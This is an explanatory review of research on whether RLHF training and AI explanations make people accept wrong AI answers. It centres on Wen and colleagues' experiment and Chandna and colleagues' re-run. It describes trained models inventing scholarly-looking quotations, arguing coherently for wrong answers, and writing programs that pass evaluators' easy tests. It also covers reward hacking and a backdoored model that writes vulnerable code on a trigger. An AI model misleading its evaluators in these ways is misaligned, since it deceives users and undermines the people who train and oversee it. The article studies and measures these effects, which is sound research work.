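# Evidence that feedback training and explanations raise acceptance of incorrect AI answers

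## How studies measure whether people accept wrong answers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and readers often lack the time or knowledge to check them. Two bodies of research examine whether common AI practices make this problem worse. The first concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward derived from human judgements. If people sometimes approve of answers that only look right, RLHF may produce more such answers. In the second, researchers show people an AI's answer with or without an explanation of why it is correct, and count how often people follow the answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

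The people in these studies are either evaluators or users. Evaluators judge whether an AI's answer is correct. In RLHF, their judgements are used to train the model, so one evaluator's blind spot can affect the answers that many other people later receive. Users decide whether to act on an answer from a finished system, and a mistake leads to one bad decision but doesn't change the model. Both groups accept or reject answers, and the same small set of rates describes how well they do it.

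### Training on human judgements

RLHF has three steps. Developers first collect human judgements of a model's outputs, often by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts those judgements and can score outputs no person has read. Finally, they optimise the policy, the language model under training, so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead counts the earlier stage that teaches a model to follow instructions as a separate step, and combines collecting judgements and fitting the reward model into one.

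For judgements that take the form of comparisons, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An output that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. The formula has no term for correctness, so fitting the model raises r for whatever people tend to prefer, whether they prefer it because it is true or because it sounds authoritative.

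Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the process that follows a model's initial training on text and now also includes reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. Human judgement matters most for qualities that are hard to specify, and he writes that the reward for these is at best a proxy for the real objective.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of whether feedback training makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. The experiment covers question answering and code, and the paper distinguishes three rewards that a less careful account would treat as one.

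- True correctness is what developers want from the model. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, sometimes several per answer, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- Human judgement is what developers can collect in practice, usually from individuals working against the clock. Such people take shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and they may approve a flawed answer because it is assertive or long.
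- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for human judgement, such as the score from a reward model. It takes over the weaknesses of the judgements behind it.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving what it was meant to measure, and sometimes while making it worse. Much of it is easy to see. For example, a summariser trained on a crude measure of word overlap can score well with barely readable text, which any reader will reject. Reward hacking is harder to see when the training reward and the human evaluators share a weakness. If people are susceptible to rhetorical argument, a reward model fitted to their judgements will score rhetoric highly, the policy will produce more of it, and human approval will rise along with the training reward while correctness stays the same. Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour that arises in this way, without the developers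 intending it, U-Sophistry. They consider it more harmful than ordinary reward hacking. They also consider it harder to produce, because the policy receives only the training reward and never the evaluators' verdicts on its new outputs, so whatever exploits the reward model must also work on people.

### The user's decision

Most research on users studies what *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls AI-advised decision making. An AI recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision based on the task, the recommendation and any explanation. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

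These labels are based on a decision's outcome, and Fok and Weld object to that. They imagine a task on which the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI has acted sensibly even when the AI turns out to be wrong, yet the outcome-based definition counts this as overreliance. They would rather judge the person's strategy by whether they follow the AI when it is more likely to be right. The objection is a good one, but the outcome-based count is still a useful measure of how often people accept wrong advice, provided that nobody reads it as a count of foolish decisions.

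How often people accept a wrong answer depends partly on how much time and effort it takes to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't make checking nearly as easy, so a study's time limits and its participants' expertise affect what it can show.

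### Approval, acceptance and error

To measure any of this, researchers need questions whose correct answers they already know. They can then compare each judgement with the truth. Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. The true-positive rate T is the share of right answers that evaluators judge correct, and the false-positive rate F is the share of wrong answers that they judge correct. The approval rate is the share of all answers that they judge correct, and the error rate is the share of all answers that they misjudge, in either direction. Two identities connect them:

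approval = aT + (1 − a)F

error = a(1 − T) + (1 − a)F

Let a be the share of answers that are right, T the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. The approval rate is then aT + (1 − a)F, and the evaluators' error rate is a(1 − T) + (1 − a)F. Each additional wrong answer they accept raises both rates by the same amount, while each additional right answer they accept raises approval and lowers error. A rise in approval could therefore mean more errors or fewer, and readers need to know T and F separately to tell which.

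Suppose evaluators judge 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. At the start, they accept 60 of the right answers (T = 60%) and 40 of the wrong ones (F = 40%), so their approval rate is 50%. They misjudge 80 answers (40 right ones rejected and 40 wrong ones accepted), so their error rate is 40%. The table compares this starting point with three possible changes.

| | T | F | Approval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
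| Starting point | 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Readier acceptance of everything | 75% | 55% | 65% | 40% |
| Readier acceptance of wrong answers only | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Better recognition of right answers | 75% | 40% | 57.5% | 32.5% |

Approval rises in all three changed cases, but it rises least in the only one where judgement improves. When evaluators become more willing to accept any answer, approval rises by 15 points but accuracy stays the same, because they accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. When only F rises, evaluators end up accepting right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their judgements are no better than chance.

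The example holds the AI's accuracy at 50%, but training can change it. When evaluators are weak, approval is a poor measure of that change. At the starting values of T and F, a model's approval rate rises only from 50% to 54% when its accuracy improves from 50% to 70%. Wen and colleagues therefore look for U-Sophistry in a rise in approval out of proportion to the rise in correctness, together with higher error and false-positive rates.

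### Discrimination and readiness to accept

The cases in the table differ in two respects. One is discrimination, how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The other is how readily they say "correct" at all. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, gives each a number:

d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(T) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means evaluators are better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means they generally tend to accept answers, and a positive c means they tend to reject them. At the starting point, d′ is 0.51 and c is zero. When evaluators become more willing to accept all answers, d′ rises only slightly, to 0.55, while c falls to −0.40. When only F rises, d′ drops to zero. When evaluators get better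 at recognizing right answers, d′ rises to 0.93.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who apply the theory to language models that audit other models, explain why an accuracy score cannot replace these two numbers. A judge's accuracy may change because the judge sees the difference between good and bad work more clearly, or because the judge has become more suspicious, and the two call for different remedies. (In their analysis a "hit" is a flawed answer that the auditor rejects, so their terms run opposite to T and F.)

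Whether a general shift towards acceptance does harm depends on the AI's accuracy. In the table, the shift from T = 60% and F = 40% to T = 75% and F = 55% left error at 40%. The same shift cuts error to 31% if the AI is right 80% of the time, and raises it to 49% if the AI is right only 20% of the time. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) model the corresponding effect for users, who fall back on their own answer when they reject the AI's. In their model, readier acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate than the AI. An explanation that simply made people more trusting could therefore improve decisions in an experiment with a strong AI without making anyone better at spotting its mistakes.

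Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the same distinction in terms of lost payoff. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. Two people who each follow the AI in half of these disagreements can get very different results if one of them picks the half in which the AI is more likely to be right. They call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss", and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss".

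### False trust

Some studies report false trust, which is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define it as the share of the answers people judge correct that are in fact wrong:

false trust = (1 − a)F / [aT + (1 − a)F]

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, whereas false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the starting case above, both equal 40%, since people accept 100 answers and 40 of those are wrong. The two measures diverge when the AI's accuracy changes. With T still at 60% and F still at 40%, false trust is about 7% if the AI is right nine times in ten and about 73% if it is right one time in five, even though people's judgement is the same in both cases.

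The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose half the answers are right, and an explanation raises acceptance of right answers (T) from 60% to 90% and acceptance of wrong answers (F) from 40% to 50%. People now accept more wrong answers, but false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, falls from 40% to 36% because they accept many more right ones. A person who accepts very few answers can also have low false trust while rejecting most of the right ones.

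This dependence on accuracy explains a common study design. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because with a nearly perfect AI, someone who trusted every answer would seldom be mistaken, and every kind of explanation would look harmless. They also report T and F directly, calling them "correct judgment" and "misjudgment". If a study reports "precision" instead, false trust is one minus that figure.

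### When training changes which errors remain

Comparing a model's false-positive rate before and after training can also mislead, because the rate depends on which wrong answers the model gives, and training changes those answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Sixty contain easy errors, which evaluators accept 20% of the time, and forty contain hard errors, which they accept 70% of the time. Evaluators therefore accept 12 answers with easy errors and 28 with hard ones, so F, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 40%. Training then corrects fifty of the easy errors and changes nothing else. Of the fifty wrong answers that remain, evaluators accept 2 with easy errors and 28 with hard ones. F has risen to 60%, even though the answers haven't become more persuasive or the evaluators more gullible, and the number of wrong answers accepted has fallen from 40 to 30.

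Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing F only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The errors on those questions can still change. A program that used to crash at once may, after training, fail only on a rare input, and evaluators would miss the second fault more often even if nothing in the program's presentation misled them. Questions with only two possible answers give a cleaner comparison, since the wrong answer is the same both times and only the argument for it can differ. Readers also cannot recover T by combining F from the shared errors with an approval rate from all the answers, because the identities above do not hold when the two rates come from different sets of answers.

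Experiments with explanations can avoid the difficulty by showing the same wrong answers to two randomly chosen groups, one with an explanation and one without. A difference in F beyond what chance would produce then comes from the explanation.

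## The training experiment on question answering and code

Researchers who study misleading models have often built them on purpose, and Wen and colleagues describe three examples. Sharma and colleagues, studying sycophancy, instructed a model to deceive the people in their human experiment. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Denison and colleagues used flawed rewards that steered a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour. These studies show how deliberately built misleading models behave, but not whether a developer who trains on human approval to get correct answers will produce a misleading model by accident.

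Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards meant to stand in for ordinary human judgement. People then spent 150 hours judging the models' answers from before and after training. They approved more answers after training, although the models were hardly more often right. Wen and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe their training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*.

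### Two tasks with known answers

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Each question has four options, and groups of three to five people with no time limit decided which one is right. The researchers kept the right option and the wrong option with the most votes. The model had to choose one of the two and write an argument for it. Two models that both got a question wrong had therefore chosen the same option and differed only in their arguments.

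The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult algorithmic exercises. The model read each problem and wrote a Python program to solve it. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, so a "wrong" program might fail all of them or only a single unusual case. This makes the code comparison looser than the one for question answering.

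The experiment used two small models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for question answering and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for code. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 examples of questions with answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate 2,148 examples of programming problems with reference programs. This produced the initial policy, or "before" model, for each task. They then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps towards outputs that score well. This stage used 8,525 questions and 2,165 programming problems.

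### What the training rewarded

For question answering the researchers built two reward models and trained a separate policy against each.

The researchers trained the task-specific reward model to predict people's verdicts, using 8,525 examples from an earlier study of debate by Khan and colleagues. In that study, people judged answers to reading questions along with arguments written by humans or GPT-4. The judges were told to do their best and had no time limit.

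The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt on any subject, read outputs from two models and pick the one they prefer. Nobody asked them to check claims against a passage. The general reward is the more informative test of U-Sophistry, the unintended kind of misleading behaviour, because its training data had no special connection with the task and AI companies use Chatbot Arena rankings to evaluate and advertise their products.

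No comparable collection of human judgements existed for code, so the researchers simulated one. In a pilot study, their evaluators relied heavily on simple unit tests of their own to check programs, averaging 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a test as simpler if more of the initial policy's programs could pass it.

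They later compared this two-test reward with the evaluators' actual verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. The reward therefore approximated these particular evaluators fairly well, including their habit of testing only easy cases, but the code model's training used no human judgements of programs. If a team's reviewers tested large inputs or read programs line by line, training would exploit a different weakness.

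### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the question-answering task through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers with experience in reading and question answering, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. After each person judged ten practice arguments, the researchers dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35. For the code task they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students who already knew Python. After a trial on ten programs, they removed those who were careless or who cheated, for example by submitting text that looked like ChatGPT's, and kept ten people.

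This screening makes inattentive workers a less likely explanation for the results. It also means the false-positive rates come from people who had shown some willingness to disagree with a model. Casual users might accept more wrong answers from either version.

For each question, an evaluator saw the passage, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages were several thousand words long, which few people can read in that time, so evaluators had to search for support or rely on what the model quoted. Code evaluators had ten minutes with the problem and the program, and could run the program on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

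Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as approval, and 50%, labeled "unsure", counted as disagreement, so an unsure evaluator was scored as right only when the answer was wrong. The false-positive rate (F) could rise because people who had disbelieved an answer came to believe it, or because unsure people became mildly convinced.

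The pay rewarded accurate judgement, with no bonus for approving. A correct verdict on a question earned $3 and any other $1.50. The code scheme also depended on confidence:

| Verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Someone with no idea whether a program works would earn an average of $5 by guessing with full confidence, $3 by guessing with 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Full confidence always pays best on average. The researchers say they wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

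The researchers used 250 questions from each dataset. On 200 of these, the two models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts so that approval, correctness and error reflected each model's usual performance. They computed false-positive rates only from questions that both models got wrong, so each rate is based on roughly 100 questions.

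### What changed after training

The table gives the main published results. The last column is from a test of whether individual evaluators' error rates rose.

| Setting | Approval rate | Error rate | False-positive rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.003 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.003 |
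| Code | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.049 |

The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general reward and 18.3 for code. In both question-answering settings, evaluators caught more than half of the wrong answers before training and about a third afterwards. They also became more confident in their mistakes. On questions, they more often called a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence. On code, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers suggest that programmers who knew the problems were hard hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

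To check whether a few gullible people had produced these averages, the researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% (nine of ten) with code. The p-values come from paired t-tests on these individual changes. The code result barely meets the conventional 0.05 threshold and comes from only ten evaluators.

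These tests concern the error rate, but the uncertainty in the false-positive rates can be estimated roughly. If each of about 100 wrong answers received one verdict before training and one after, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points. The increases are between 2.7 and 3.5 times that size. The true uncertainty is probably larger, especially for code, because many of the verdicts came from the same person. Another sign of uncertainty is that the table gives two baselines for the same initial question-answering model, 41.0% and 46.7%, depending on which questions and verdicts enter the comparison.

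Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators tried less hard on the trained model's answers. On questions, people used the full three minutes for both models. On code, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 seconds on the initial model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs. The evidence is weaker for questions because, when everyone uses all the available time, time spent can't show whether one kind of answer needed more checking than another.

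### An estimate for all the answers

Because the false-positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, they don't show how evaluators treated right answers. The paper doesn't report the true-positive rate (T). Approval and error rates do cover all the answers, however, and the two identities that connect them with T and F can be solved for the missing quantities. With a as the model's accuracy, adding the identities removes T, and subtracting one from the other removes F:

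approval + error = a + 2(1 − a)F

approval − error = 2aT − a

If accuracy stays the same during training, the changes follow directly:

change in F = (change in approval + change in error) / [2(1 − a)]

change in T = (change in approval − change in error) / (2a)

The results below are derived estimates that do not appear in the paper. They assume 50% accuracy on questions, the rate expected from guessing between two options, and 35% on code. Chandna and colleagues provide some support for the code figure. They measured 35% for a released version of the code model from before reinforcement learning and describe this as similar to the paper's initial policy.

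| Setting | Change in approval | Change in error | Estimated change in F | Estimated change in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +22 | −10 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +17 | +2 |
| Code | +14.3 | +14.4 | +22 | 0 |

In the code row, evaluators accepted about 14 more programs out of every 100 than before. Their error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount, so the net increase in approvals consisted entirely of programs that didn't work.

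In these estimates, F rises while T barely changes in two settings and falls in the third, so evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general increase in trust would have raised both T and F. With the task-specific reward, people accepted more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. The fall in T may partly reflect doubt, since a right answer counted as rejected if the evaluator was unsure about it.

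The error rates alone, without the approval figures, support the same reading. When half the answers are right, T minus F equals 1 minus twice the error rate. With the task-specific reward, this gap goes from 14 points in favour of right answers to 17 points in favour of wrong ones. Evaluators were then wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With the general reward, the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 4. On code, if 35% of programs are correct, someone who rejected every program would be wrong 35% of the time. Evaluators did slightly better than that before the feedback training (31.3%) and considerably worse after it (45.7%).

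The assumed accuracy affects the size of the changes but not their direction. If accuracy on questions were between 40% and 60%, F would rise by 18 to 27 points with the task-specific reward and by 14 to 21 points with the general one. If accuracy on code were between 25% and 45%, F would rise by 19 to 26 points.

The assumption that accuracy stayed constant can be partly checked. Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. If accuracy fell from 50% to 48.2%, and evaluators at first accepted 46.7% of wrong answers, F would have risen by about 16 points instead of 17, and T by a little under 3 instead of 2. Wen and colleagues describe the change in correctness in the other two settings as small. A two-point change in either direction would alter the estimates for those settings by about a point at most.

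The estimates also broadly agree with the published false-positive rates, although the two cover different answers. The published increase is larger for questions with the general reward (23.5 points against 17) and smaller for code (18.3 against 22). The whole-sample figures include questions that only one model got wrong. Each comparison has only 50 sampled questions from that group, so differences of this size are not surprising.

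### How wrong answers passed

Evaluators wrote reasons for their verdicts, and the researchers used these to work out what had convinced them. The researchers illustrate each pattern with selected cases but don't count how often it occurred, so the cases show some ways evaluators came to accept wrong answers but not which was most common.

Both question-answering models invented evidence. The initial model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's looked more scholarly. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, which readers can use without paying. Both models chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money. The initial model gave a general argument that publishers could reinvest their earnings. The trained model produced what looked like long quotations, with named economists, dates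 and sums, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. One evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". But the sums describe benefits to national economies and have no clear bearing on publishers' income, which a reader impressed by them could easily have missed.

In other cases the trained model quoted genuine fragments of the passage. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both the initial and the trained model wrongly answered that they were aliens. An evaluator noticed that the initial model's quotation didn't show that they weren't robots. The trained model assembled several fragments about life beyond the stars and strange behaviour, and an evaluator judged that it had provided "the evidence needed". Checking these fragments against the story doesn't expose the error, because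 the story does contain them. The evaluator would have to find the parts of the story that the model left out.

The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The initial model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject its argument. Its logical errors were also easier to spot. For example, when asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from fully open ones, it defended the wrong option, that hybrids use "green" practices and fully open journals use "gold" ones (two forms of open access). But its argument described hybrids as a mix of both, and an evaluator objected that such a mixture couldn't be the difference. The trained model defended the same option with reasoning in which each step seemed to follow from the last. One step was false, but the evaluator thought the logic was reasonable.

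These results fit how the researchers trained the model. The reward models gave higher scores to arguments that resembled ones people had approved of. People seldom approve of an argument that contradicts itself, and removing the contradiction improves the argument whether or not its conclusion is true. Training could therefore make the model better at defending wrong answers without teaching it to find right ones.

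Evaluators accepted incorrect programs for other reasons. The initial model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's often passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never been exposed to those tests in training. In one exercise, about counting words and characters in a text, the initial model's program failed every APPS test and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. The trained model's program also passed four tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was 100% confident that it was correct.

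Another exercise asked how a driver should use winter tyres that last for a fixed number of days. The trained model's program counted the days below freezing, divided that count by the number of days the tyres last and rounded up, ignoring how the cold days were spread over the winter. It passed three of the evaluator's tests and 44.7% of the APPS tests. The initial program had failed the evaluator's first test and passed 34.2% of the APPS tests.

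The trained program was at least somewhat closer to correct in that exercise, but further away in others. In one of these, the task was to determine whether parts of a list of 1s and −1s could be rearranged to sum to zero. The initial program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its main check was in a short, separate function, where evaluators quickly found the mistake. The trained program passed 26.8%. It used nested loops and no separate functions, so evaluators struggled to follow it and turned to their own tests, all of which it passed. Among wrong programs overall, the trained model's also had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code.

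Training also removed some mistakes that evaluators knew to look for. Many evaluators first checked for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads an item before the start of a list. In an exercise about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, they caught the error in the initial model's program this way. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such line, and an evaluator approved it after it passed all five tests the evaluator had written.

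Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit human-written tests, but much of the evidence has a simpler explanation. The training reward favoured programs that passed easy tests, evaluators also wrote easy tests, and programs that passed one kind tended to pass the other. The reward did not measure readability and no reader took part in the training, so training could not have favoured tangled code for confusing readers. The loss of clear structure was more likely a by-product, though it still made mistakes harder for evaluators to find. It is debatable whether evaluators have been persuaded when they accept a program because they failed to find its mistakes.

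Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors by probing the models' internal activity. This method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model.

### Training on correctness instead

If a flawed reward caused the increase in false positives, a reward based on the truth should remove most of it. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained the models again and rewarded them only for being correct, which meant choosing the right option on questions and writing a program that passed every APPS test on code. Evaluators then judged the results on a random 160 of the 250 questions in each dataset.

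Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Any increase in the false-positive rate was much smaller than under the original rewards. The improvement in correctness shows that this training procedure could make the models more accurate when the reward favored accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain why wrong answers became so much more convincing in the main experiment.

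The two tasks differ in how strongly they support blaming the reward's flaws. On code, the original reward and its replacement both depended on whether programs passed tests. The original used only the two easiest tests and the replacement used all of them, so little changed except how well the reward tracked correctness. Evaluators' confidence also matched the programs' actual correctness better with the replacement. This is good evidence that the narrowness of the original tests was responsible.

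For question answering, the replacement rewarded the right option and also stopped rewarding the argument. The resulting arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure", which the scoring treated as disagreement. That alone would keep the false-positive rate down, even if evaluators were no better at recognising errors. A closer comparison would have rewarded convincing arguments only when the chosen option was right. The question-answering run shows that rewarding convincing arguments made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers, but without that comparison it can't show how much of the effect would remain if the answers were also reliably checked.

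## The re-run that disputes the training result

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to test whether feedback from an AI, instead of people, would also train a model to mislead, and they planned to build on the code that Wen and colleagues had released. When they repeated the original training, the models behaved strangely, so they read through the code and concluded that bugs may account for much of the reported effect. They posted their findings on LessWrong, an online forum, on 1 December 2025, and later presented them in the blog post track at ICLR 2026.

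They agree that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, a risk that Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied. But they doubt that the experiment shows much about ordinary training on annotators' judgements, and they think flaws in the set-up considerably inflated the published increases.

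### What the models could see

On the question-answering task, a reward model needs the passage to assess whether an argument fits it. According to Chandna and colleagues, while the policy was training, the code gave both reward models only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument. The task-specific model also lacked the passage earlier, when the researchers fitted it to people's verdicts, so it could learn only which features of an argument tend to go with a favourable verdict.

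The code gave the policy only the first 482 tokens, roughly 350 words, of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Some cut was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was 8.5 times lower.

To estimate how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage, with the question and answer options. GPT-4o first picked the right answer using the full passage, then judged whether the shortened one was enough to reach that answer unambiguously. It judged the shortened passage insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly from the full passage, so it could do the reading task. "Unambiguously" is a strict standard, though, since the opening of a story may make one option more likely without settling the question.

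These figures put a rough ceiling on what training could achieve. Suppose a policy answers correctly whenever the shortened passage settles the question and guesses otherwise. It would be right on 56.8% of the validation questions, 13.6% from reading and 43.2% from lucky guesses. The initial policy was already right about 52% of the time, so training could add only about five points. If training made the arguments more convincing at all, approval was almost bound to rise faster than correctness. For question answering, the finding that correctness didn't improve is therefore weak evidence of what RLHF does to a model that can read the full passage.

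After training, the policies in the re-run answered about 98% of the two-option questions with the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. This strange behaviour prompted the audit. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which they hadn't known.

A policy that always answers B is right only as often as B is the right option, and it argues for B whatever the passage contains. The audit doesn't establish that the trained models in the human study did the same, but the released initial model suggests that they may have. If so, evaluators were reading arguments for an arbitrary answer, and the rise in the false-positive rate measures how much more persuasive those arguments became.

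### The limits on code

For code problems, the released settings allowed 384 tokens for the problem description and another 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of every description and checked whether it was still there after truncation. The marker was cut off in roughly 30% of cases (about 35% in their summary). Some of the reference programs supplied with the problems also exceeded the output limit.

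Chandna and colleagues suggest two ways these limits could have made programs harder to judge. A policy might write denser code to avoid running out of space, or add complexity to cover cases that the missing part of a description could have specified. They tested neither suggestion, because they did no new training on code. In the forum version, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on code.

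### Training with the full story

The new training runs covered question answering with the general reward model, which was fitted to Chatbot Arena comparisons. Chandna and colleagues first ran the training with approximately the original set-up and got the original pattern, with the reward model's score rising while accuracy fell slightly.

They then made several changes at once. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 can't process that much text, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens. The new policy had to reason before answering, instead of answering and then justifying its answer as the original had. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the one in Khan and colleagues' debate study, which supplied the human verdicts used for the task-specific reward.

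With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy came to use both letters fairly evenly. Finally, they ran an ablation, which removes part of a set-up to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model.

| Set-up | Policy | Access to the story | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
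| Original, repeated | Llama 2 7B, answer first | Policy: 482 tokens; reward model: none | Rose | Fell slightly |
| All changes | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Both: full story | Rose | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Policy: shortened; reward model: none | Rose | Stayed near chance |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the policy and the reward model could read the story. The policy became much more accurate when they could, and hardly improved when they couldn't. This is the best-supported result of the re-run, and it shows that a reward model fitted to general human preferences can train a policy towards correct answers on this task.

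The size of the gain is less certain. In a training curve in the appendix, accuracy rises from 36% to 70% over 30,000 episodes. On a question with two options, 36% is well below chance, so some early responses probably contained no usable answer. Chandna and colleagues report that, early in training, the policy sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning before answering. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish a response, but that can't be the main explanation, because the policy in the ablation had to learn the same format and ended near chance.

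Chandna and colleagues also told the policy that a fact checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified. They told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations and to give wrong answers a low score. The fact check directly counters the invented quotations that had impressed evaluators in the original study, so the revised set-up both restores the missing text and adds a defence against fabrication. It could also favour persuasive writing, because the policy's instructions asked for persuasiveness and an assertive, scholarly tone.

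### Whether missing text explains the reward hacking

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original training runs entirely to the missing text, but their ablation doesn't fit that claim. In the ablation, they define reward hacking as a rising training reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition it didn't return when they removed the text again. Something else they had changed, either the model or the prompts, must have been enough to prevent it.

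They acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, they could do only one run at a time, and they often waited days for access. They argue that either explanation would damage the original finding. If a newer model removes the reward hacking, the finding may not carry over to other models, and if modest changes to the prompts remove it, the finding may not carry over to more realistic training. This is a fair point about how fragile the result is, but it's separate from the claim that missing text caused everything.

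Wen and colleagues define reward hacking more broadly, without requiring accuracy to fall. In the ablation, accuracy barely moved while the training reward apparently rose, according to a note by Chandna and colleagues that covers all their plots. That counts as reward hacking under the broader definition. It disappears when the models can read the story and returns when they can't, which supports the claim about missing text better than the result under the narrower definition does.

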